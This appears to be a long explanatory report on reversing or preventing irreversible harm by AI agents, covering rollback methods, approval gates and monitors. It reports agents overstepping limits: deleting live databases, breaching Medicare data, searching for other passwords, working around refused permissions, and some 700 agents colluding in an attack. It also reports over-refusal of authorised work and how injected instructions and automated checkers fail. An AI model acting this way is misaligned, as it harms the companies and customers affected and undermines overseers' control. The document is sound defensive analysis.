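The agents did disclose non-public information to OpenAI, but there is no sign that it included any individual's health or crime records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the Medicare material was not very sensitive and that the government had since published it, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*. Publishing statistics removes most of the harm from their early disclosure, but a government couldn't remedy a leak of medical records that way.

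Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On the evidence so far, the failure was irreversible but not catastrophic. But the government hasn't released the full report of its review, and much of the public account of what the agent did comes from OpenAI.

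An earlier breach in Australia suggests how much worse a disclosure can be. In May 2024 MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, reported a cyberattack that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. Cyprus Mail noted that the company later went into administration, a form of insolvency. No one has reported that an AI agent was involved, but an agent with access to such records could cause the same harm.

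People also took far longer to notice the Medicare breach than the deletions. A missing database stops a business from working, so somebody soon complains, but copying data leaves the original in place. The government's systems never detected the break-in. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent that time checking the facts. It then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

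Messages that agents send to outsiders are also hard to take back. According to The Insider, Anthropic has described cases in which Claude sent police a false tip about a murder and its agents submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications to the US State Department. Someone can compensate by withdrawing an application or telling the police to ignore a tip, but that can't return any time officials have already spent on the false information.

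### What case reports leave out

Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who lost a dissertation. We can't calculate a failure rate from these complaints because nobody has published how many runs ended without trouble. A dozen such cases would be alarming if there had been 1,000 runs, but reassuring if there had been a billion.

The Medicare case is one of the few with some indication of the total number of runs. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to emails that Information Age examined. We still can't calculate a usable rate, because we don't know how many of those runs could reach outside systems or how many breaches the review missed. The runs also involved internal models in training and testing, so any rate might not apply to the agents that companies use.

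News coverage also overrepresents dramatic losses. Suppose agents wrongly delete 1,000 databases in a year and companies quickly restore all but 10. If journalists hear about half of the permanent losses but only one in 100 of the quick repairs, they will report five permanent losses and about ten repairs. Readers would conclude that a third of such deletions are permanent, when the true share is 1%.

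Other failures never reach the news because nobody notices them or because the affected company keeps quiet. An agent that merges two customers' records may do lasting harm without causing a visible crisis. We therefore can't assume that serious failures are rarer than the headlines suggest. Incident reports may overstate how often deletions are permanent and also miss most disclosures of data.

The evidence is strongest for PocketOS, because Crane and Railway agree on what the agent did and on the recovery even though they were in dispute. It is weakest for the 48,000 files, where there is only one account and no independent check. Public incident databases don't provide that check, since they draw on the same news stories. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry records that Railway helped recover the data, but a reader who saw only the earliest reports would have got the outcome wrong.

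The well-documented PocketOS incident shows that one agent with one token can delete a company's live database in seconds, even when nobody has asked it to delete anything. Companies should check whether their own backups would survive such a deletion, even without an estimate of how often these failures happen.

The deletions are much less informative about large groups of agents, because each reportedly involved only one agent. They don't show how the risk grows when a company runs 10,000 agents, or whether a second agent would have caught the mistake or repeated it.

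The main exception is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated, more than 50 of them within hours of the first message. About 700 joined the attack. If tests of single agents had suggested a 10% chance of joining, and failures had been independent, about 120 agents would have been expected to join and 700 would have been practically impossible. The failures weren't independent, so tests of agents working alone could have badly underestimated how many would act together.

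## Tests of methods for undoing what an agent has done

PocketOS got its data back because a copy of the whole database survived, but restoring such a copy also erases any correct work done since it was made. Researchers have tested more selective methods, most adapted from ideas that database engineers developed decades ago.

### Checkpoints and logs of actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that a program can return to later. *L3M* (2026) describes a simple version for files. Before an agent changes a file, the program running the agent saves the old contents, and at the end of each turn it bundles these copies into one entry in an undo journal. The program can use the journal to restore the old contents, but it can't undo sending code to an outside server, where other people may already have seen it.

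A checkpoint covers only what someone arranged to save. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring only some parts of an agent system can leave those parts out of step with the rest, while mailboxes, payment systems and other outside services are not rolled back.

Returning to a checkpoint can also erase what an agent learned from its mistake, so the agent may repeat it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that saved a checkpoint before every action. When a reviewing model flagged a mistake, the system returned the environment and the agent's recent memory to an earlier checkpoint but kept notes on what had failed and why. This raised average success rates on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points. The system could restore each test environment completely, but a company can't return its customers or its bank to an earlier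 state.

A program can keep a log of each action and its inverse, the action that reverses it, instead of copying the whole state. For example, the program can reverse a change of address only if the log contains the old address. The program runs the inverses in order from the latest action to the earliest. If an agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the program removes the file before the folder.

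A log is much less useful when nobody knows whether an action took effect. If an agent sends a refund and the connection drops before the bank confirms it, a second attempt may pay the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small Llama models in 2,880 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, everything worked. In the other, an outside service carried out the action but its confirmation got lost.

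The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they lost the confirmation on tasks they had completed normally, they recovered correctly only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Keeping a log on the agent's side lowered that only to 51.7%, because the log couldn't record what the outside service had done.

Putting a unique label on each request lets a service detect and ignore repeats. This eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported such labels, but most services didn't, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45.4%. Larger commercial models also recovered much less reliably than they completed normal tasks. Even a better model would need a way to check whether the first refund went through.

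### Sagas and a trip that falls through

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to stop long database jobs from holding up short ones. A long job is split into a series of smaller transactions, called a saga, and other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the transactions in the saga finish or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did.

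Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step j fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, illustrate this with five bookings for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the fourth booking fails because the Cologne hotel is full. With invented cancellation fees, the result might be:

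| Step | Booking | Result | Compensation | Cost of cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Booked | Cancel it third | $150 |
| 2 | Berlin hotel | Booked | Cancel it second | Nothing |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | Booked | Cancel it first | $60 |
| 4 | Cologne hotel | Failed | None needed | Nothing |
| 5 | Flight home | Never attempted | None needed | Nothing |

The saga has worked as designed, but the traveller has lost $210 and has no trip. The agent would probably have done better to look for another hotel in Cologne before cancelling anything. It would also have avoided the loss by booking both hotels first, since it could have cancelled the Berlin hotel for free.

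Compensation can fail too. If each of the three cancellations has an independent 95% chance of going through, all three succeed only 86% of the time. When any of them fails, somebody has to try again or finish the job by hand. Sah and colleagues list five kinds of fault, including faults during compensation, but they didn't test that kind, only three of the other four.

### SagaLLM: remembering which steps are done

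Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, adapts sagas to teams of agents. It keeps three kinds of record outside the agents' memory: the data they are working on, a log of each operation with its compensation, and a map of the dependencies between operations. Separate agents check the results, and a serious failure triggers the compensations.

The SagaLLM paper compared its system with four models working alone (Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1) on four planning problems. In one, several friends had to reach a wedding by 3 pm, but at 1 pm an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport at 1 pm, although under the original plan the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. Checking the new plan against a log of completed steps would have exposed the contradiction.

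Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also say that o1 found a workable plan. They describe individual cases and give no success rates. The problems asked only for schedules, so no agent booked or cancelled anything. The experiments give some support for storing completed steps outside the model, but they don't show how often compensation works.

### STRATUS: an agent that undoes failed repairs

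Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested undo on live but simulated systems in *STRATUS*. Their system repairs faults in cloud services, the networks of computers behind many websites. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries to repair it. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it.

STRATUS measures a fault's severity by a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, during which the severity may rise, as long as it ends no higher than it started. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the undo agent reverses the logged commands, latest first, until the severity returns to 15.

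Chen and colleagues prove that the severity other agents see between repairs never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo works exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To make the first assumption more realistic, STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes affecting outside systems are still difficult to undo perfectly.

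They compared STRATUS with three other systems on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, and also tested it without some of its features. All of these versions used GPT-4o:

| System | Problems solved, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| ReAct | 3 |
| Flash | 5 |
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 2 |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 |
| STRATUS with retries and undo | 9 |

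Retrying helped very little when the agent did not first undo its last attempt. The agent solved nine of the thirteen problems with undo and three without it, a large difference, though the sample is small. Undo therefore made the agent more capable as well as safer. STRATUS cost about four times as much per problem as AIOpsLab's own agent, $0.88 against $0.21.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. This is weaker evidence because in eight problems STRATUS restarted the failed components, which happened to clear the artificial faults. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

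### POLAR: looking for an inverse before acting

Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether it can be undone, whereas STRATUS undoes bad actions afterwards. For each tool, a person writes down what would reverse its effect, under what conditions and with what loss. POLAR then looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one. It scores each step from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible), and the sequence gets the lowest of its steps' scores. POLAR blocks the action if no such sequence exists or if the sequence scores below 0.8.

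Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared POLAR with three alternatives: no safeguard, a method in which another model criticises each action, and a simplified saga. The reward measured whether the agent completed its task correctly.

POLAR raised the average reward in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it helped the four weaker models and did better than the critic with all six models. Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.47, for example, but the reward for the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. There, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

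Even where the method raised reward, the search for inverses may not be the reason. Kang and colleagues also ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The list had none for the airline's tools, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain from the full method. A weak agent may do better on some tasks if it can't change anything. The researchers never ran the inverses that POLAR found, so we don't know whether they would have worked.

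### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labels that companies could use to decide what agents may do alone. They set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, such as a copy saved before the action.
2. Whoever is acting can already put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

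PocketOS didn't meet the second requirement, because only its hosting company could restore the database. Waghmare and Sufi's classes resemble Zhai and colleagues' four, with an extra class for such cases:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
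| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting data that only the hosting company can restore | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Publishing private data | Never act alone |

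The researchers labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). More than half of the 203 tools that change something were therefore in R4. These counts don't show how often agents use each tool, and any tool that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

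The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and left two unrated. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were in a higher class and six were in a lower one. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1 (restorable), Sufi kept one in that class and moved 30 higher. One reviewer's judgement doesn't settle which label is right, but a company shouldn't let an agent act alone just because a tool's draft label is R1.

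Many tools already carry hints about whether they only read data or can destroy it. For the 481 tools with comparable hints, a standard conversion of the hints into classes differed from the draft labels 118 times. It would have let agents use 20 tools without approval that the draft labels marked as needing approval. The hints also cannot indicate that compensation is possible.

### Restoring a file that somebody else has edited

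Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent does. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit and got the same results with all four test files:

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
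| Edited another paragraph | Removes both edits | Leaves both edits | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Removes both edits | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the saved copy always erased any work the colleague had done. Merging was more selective, but when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

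In databases too, undoing an agent's action could destroy someone else's later work. In one test, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table, including the new row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have counted as a perfect recovery in a simple before-and-after comparison. In Git, when a colleague had added a change after the agent's, undoing the latest change removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place.

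Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software around it, so a single label for "close tab" can't be right in every case. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These tests used small invented files, and the edits happened one after another. They didn't include two agents changing the same file at once, which would be much more common in a company with 10,000 agents.

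### Replaying recorded attacks

A company could use the classes in an approval gate. To see how well this might work, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read, and the other 1,209 were harmless. The attacker achieved the goal in 47 of the 949, and the researchers could link 29 of those 47 to a particular action.

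| Rule for asking a person | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate that treats opening a web page as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule about changes, with only nine more requests. But it caught all 11 because of how it treats web pages. An agent can leak private data by opening a web address that contains it, even though opening a page looks like reading. So once an agent has read any data, the gate treats opening a page as a possible disclosure, unless the site is on an approved list. Adding this precaution to the simple rule would probably have worked about as well.

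The gate also didn't reduce the burden on people. It would have requested approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have gone uninterrupted. In this data, making file changes easier to undo would hardly have reduced the number of requests, since saving copies of private files before changing them removed just one of the 1,904.

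A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions or approved them without looking closely. Newer models may also fall for different attacks. The recorded agents used different tools from the 536 in the list, so the researchers had to classify the agents' tools separately, and the replay doesn't test most of the draft labels.

### Memory, workflows and outside effects

Rollback is rare in research on agents that remember things between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 (6%), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey concentrates on agents with lasting memory and isn't a complete census, so it doesn't show what share of commercial products have an undo feature.

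Ding and colleagues point out that the 27 works combine three kinds of rollback. Rolling back memory removes or corrects something the agent has stored. Rolling back a workflow compensates for the finished steps of a job that has failed partway. Rolling back an outside effect undoes an action such as a completed payment. This last kind is the rarest, and it matters most because correcting an agent's memory doesn't reverse the payment.

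### When other agents have built on the mistake

With many agents, one mistake can require all three kinds of rollback. Suppose that at 9:00 in the invented company, Agent A merges the records of two customers, both named Maria Lopez. At 9:30 Agent B sees the combined purchases and adds a $50 loyalty credit to the merged record. At 10:00 Agent C emails one of the customers a statement listing both people's purchases. An employee notices the mistake at noon.

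Splitting the record again corrects only what Agent A did. Working backwards, the company has to deal with each agent's action:

- **Agent C:** Nobody can take back the email. The company can only apologise to the customer whose purchases it disclosed.
- **Agent B:** The company can cancel the credit if the customer hasn't spent it. Agent B may also have noted that Maria Lopez is a frequent buyer, and somebody has to delete that too.
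- **Agent A:** The company can restore the two original records from saved copies, but has to work out which customer made each purchase since 9:00.

Restoring the whole database to its state at 9:00 would erase other agents' work too, and the email would still be in the customer's inbox.

The company also has to find out that the merge caused the credit and the email. A log of changes would list the $50 credit but not the reason for it, so the log must also record what each agent read before it acted. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every action to the stored information that justified it, and SagaLLM's map of dependencies has a similar purpose. But *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) observes that other work on undoing agents' actions keeps the recovery record inside the program that wrote it. If the three agents run in separate programs,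 there may be no single record that shows the whole chain of events.

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more there is to trace. As an illustration, suppose that two new actions rely on the mistake in the first hour, and that two more rely on each of those in the next hour, and so on. If 1% of such actions are irreversible, the chance that the company can't fully undo the damage rises quickly:

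| Time before someone notices | Later actions that relied on the mistake | Chance that at least one is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2 | 2% |
| 5 hours | 62 | 46% |
| 10 hours | 2,046 | Practically certain |

Many mistakes would spread more slowly, since agents may not look at a customer's record for weeks. Some later actions would be correct, but somebody would have to check each one.

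STRATUS avoids most of this problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time and checking the result before the next one starts. That would be too slow for the invented company. If each group of up to 20 commands took 30 seconds, the agents could take at most 57,600 actions a day instead of a million. The company could lock each customer's record separately, so agents working on other customers could continue. Agent A would have to lock both Maria Lopez records, and Agents B and C would have to wait until something had checked the merge.

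## Safety practices for actions that cannot be undone

Nobody could take back the email that showed one customer named Maria Lopez the purchases of another customer with the same name. When an action cannot be undone, a company has to reduce the risk before the agent acts. It can give agents fewer opportunities to do irreversible harm, make failure less likely at each one, keep agents from failing together, or limit the damage a failure can do.

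Suppose agents get n chances a day to do irreversible harm, each chance goes wrong with probability p, and each failure costs L. The average daily loss is then

n × p × L

Dividing any one of these by ten divides the average loss by ten. Preventing failures from happening together doesn't change the average, but it makes a day of overwhelming losses less likely.

### Fewer chances to do irreversible harm

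If a storage system blocks an agent's requests to delete a database, the data is safe from that agent even when it has wrongly concluded that a backup exists. Giving each program only the access its job requires is called "least privilege". Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend it for AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They also recommend login details that expire when a job ends, and issuing those for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, so that an agent that needs to delete records for ten minutes a day is able to do so less than 1% of the time.

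In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, prefers technical limits like these to written instructions. The incident reports support this preference, because three of the agents deleted live data despite instructions that should have prevented it.

A company can also keep some tasks away from agents altogether. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted requests to its own IT department. For each type of request, Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

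| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve them without an engineer, who later audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Releases of live software, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the top row as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an auditor can revoke that access later, but the person may already have copied the files. IMDA's account shows how a company can divide the work, but it doesn't include the error rates needed to tell how much safer the division made it.

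The invented company could let only ten of its 10,000 agents delete records, instead of withholding the task from all of them. The other 9,990 would have to send requests to those ten. This doesn't reduce n if the ten agents carry out every request they receive, but it gives the company one place to check deletions. It also makes those ten agents much more dangerous if they fail.

Permissions fail when an agent finds another way to get access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other passwords, much as the PocketOS agent found its token. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A company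 therefore needs to know which passwords its agents could reach, as well as which ones it gave them.

### Agents that stop when something is missing

An agent can lower p by pausing when it lacks what it needs to act safely. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this informed abstention. The agent stops before its next action, states what is missing, and then asks the user, makes one limited check or hands the decision to a person. They distinguish three reasons to stop:

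- **Missing information:** A manager asks for a bonus for Sarah without giving an amount or saying which Sarah.
- **An unverified assumption:** The agent can't confirm that its last command worked.
- **Missing authority:** The next step would create a commitment that the user hasn't explicitly approved.

The study tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks where the agent should stop and 24 where the user had already supplied what was needed. Each model worked first without a safety rule, then with a written instruction to pause, and finally with a separate program that checked each action before it ran. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of authorised tasks completed.

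| Model | No safety rule | Written instruction | Separate program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

When given the written instruction, GPT-4o refused nearly all the work users had authorised. The separate program was safer and more useful than the instruction, and blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions for each of the seven models. The actions it didn't block may not all have caused harm, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think some agents refused on their own before the program ran. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

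The program can recognise a missing folder name much more easily than a wrong one. If an agent fills in every field but has confused the archive with a duplicate, nothing appears to be missing. Someone also has to write the requirements for each tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a small set but a serious burden for hundreds.

Developers can also lower p through adversarial training, in which they look for situations that lead an agent to do harm and train it to behave better in them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend doing this in simulations, where a mistake has no real consequences. However, an agent may improve only in situations like those its developers thought of.

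Anthropic used a similar process on a program that checks agents' actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the program, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the program missed fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the improvement came mainly from giving the program more information about the systems it was protecting, so it isn't strong evidence for adversarial training itself.

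### Approval gates when requests are frequent

An approval gate stops an action until a person or a separate program allows it. If 1% of the invented company's million daily actions need a person's approval, employees have to answer 10,000 requests a day. At one minute per request, this takes 21 people working eight hours without a break.

The real share of tool calls that need approval could be much higher than 1%. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, their gate would have sent 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or 22%, for approval. At that rate, the company would have to answer about 217,000 requests a day.

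*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them. Reviewers may then start approving requests by reflex, so a company can have little protection even with a person at every checkpoint.

Anthropic has the best evidence on how carefully people review agents' actions. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic later found that users approved 97% of requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

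Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with an AI agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured, and the dangerous command could never run. They stopped it in only 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

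Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because the company offers an automated alternative. The testers also had less to lose than programmers protecting their own work, so real reviewers may do better. On the other hand, every tester saw a dangerous command within one session, and it is hard to stay alert for something much rarer. If one irreversible action in a million is catastrophic, an employee who reviews 100 a day would see a catastrophic one about every 27 years.

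Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even if the script deletes files. These counts don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because the sample includes only reports of damage.

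Asking for human approval more often can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the system sent all 125 test actions to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones did, even though some of them skipped review. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, and the exact percentages wouldn't apply to real people.

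### Keeping gates for the few irreversible actions

One option is to ask people to review only the actions that nobody can undo. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Suppose a company narrows its agents' permissions until they take only 1,000 irreversible actions a day. Twenty employees could then review 50 each and spend several minutes on every one.

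This is better than sending them 10,000 requests, but tiredness is only part of the reason people miss dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, people missed about 83% of them even early in a session. If they did no better with a short queue, requiring their approval would reduce p by only about a sixth.

Asking people for approval less often may not make them stricter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 non-programmers each supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

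The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule would have stopped those actions without relying on anyone's attention.

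How an agent asks for permission may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests for permission. Some people may have rejected plans as a matter of taste, but a plan is also easier to understand than a line of code. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stating in the request whether the action can be undone. For a deletion, the most useful detail would probably be the date of the latest working backup.

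A company also needs to know whether its reviewers are catching mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. IMDA warns that reviewers who rarely reject anything may be approving by reflex. But if agents almost never make mistakes, a careful reviewer will rarely reject anything either. A more direct test is to plant dangerous requests that can't run, as Anthropic did. If reviewers stop 90 of 100 planted requests, the company can be fairly confident that they would stop between 82% and 95% of similar ones.

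Irreversible actions may also be more common than the reply assumes. IMDA counts sending messages, making payments and permanently deleting data as irreversible. If 5% of the company's actions are emails to customers, its agents send 50,000 a day, and nobody could review them all carefully. The company would have to restrict what the emails can contain, for example by letting agents only fill in a fixed template.

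### Combining permissions with approval

Before the company restricts anything, suppose that all million daily actions could do unrecoverable harm and that each goes catastrophically wrong with probability one in a million. Permissions then reduce the irreversible actions to 1,000, and approval stops a share c of the bad ones. The chance of at least one unrecoverable failure in a day becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^1,000

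| Safeguards | Chance in a day | Chance in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | Practically certain |
| Permissions only | 0.1% | 31% |
| Permissions, and approval that stops 13.6% of bad actions | 0.086% | 27% |
| Permissions, and approval that stops 90% of bad actions | 0.01% | 3.6% |

Restricting permissions accounts for most of the reduction in risk because it divides the number of chances for an irreversible failure by 1,000, while the better approval gate divides p, the probability of failure at each chance, by ten.

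An automated approver has come closer to the 90% figure than people have. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, it missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so if the company used it on all million actions, it would block about 4,000 good ones a day.

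The calculation assumes that the approver's mistakes are unrelated to the agents'. If half of the agents' catastrophic mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the approver shares, for instance because both run on the same model, the approver stops none of those mistakes and 90% of the rest. The daily risk is then 0.055%, more than five times what the company calculated.

A flaw that appears suddenly is worse. Suppose an update to the shared model makes agents mistake some archived records for duplicates, so that one irreversible action in 100 is a wrong deletion. The approver has the same flaw and approves every wrong deletion. The company should expect ten wrong deletions on the first day, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Even if only one update in 100 has such a flaw, the chance of a wrong deletion on the day of an update is about 1%, or 100 times the 0.01% in the table.

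People and models can miss the same things too. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of those 116. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have been expected to stop about 16. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that both missed may have looked less dangerous.

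Anthropic tries to limit one kind of shared failure by hiding the agent's explanations from the checking model, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, but these may not show where the agent got a folder name or whether the folder has a backup.

### Keeping agents from failing together

A company can release an updated agent in stages so that a flaw doesn't reach all 10,000 agents at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access and expanding it gradually. If the company gave the flawed update to 100 agents first, and irreversible actions were spread evenly, those agents would take ten of them a day. The chance of a wrong deletion on the first day would be 9.6%, compared with near certainty for a full release.

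But this also means the company would probably learn nothing from the first day, and would learn something only after losing data. A safer first stage is to have the updated agents propose deletions without carrying them out. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw, provided the people or programs checking them don't share the agents' misunderstanding.

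Using several different models may prevent a flaw in one from affecting every agent. The measurements of shared errors suggest that this reduces joint failures without eliminating them. Using different models does not protect against a faulty instruction that every model reads correctly. It can also raise the chance that at least one agent fails, because any of the models may have a flaw.

An automatic halt stops agents when something looks wrong. Claude Code's automated check stops the agent and prompts a person to step in after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the program. A company with many agents also needs to count blocked actions across all of them. Suppose a bad instruction leads each of 10,000 agents to try to delete a different customer's records, and the check misses 11% of attempts at random. If the company counts blocked attempts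 separately for each agent, about 1,100 first attempts succeed. If it stops every agent after ten blocked attempts in total, about one deletion succeeds.

That figure assumes the attempts come one after another and the halt is instantaneous. If all 10,000 agents act within the same second, the halt comes too late. It also never triggers if the check approves every attempt. The company could instead trigger the halt when deletions per minute exceed a fixed limit, which doesn't require judging whether a deletion is right.

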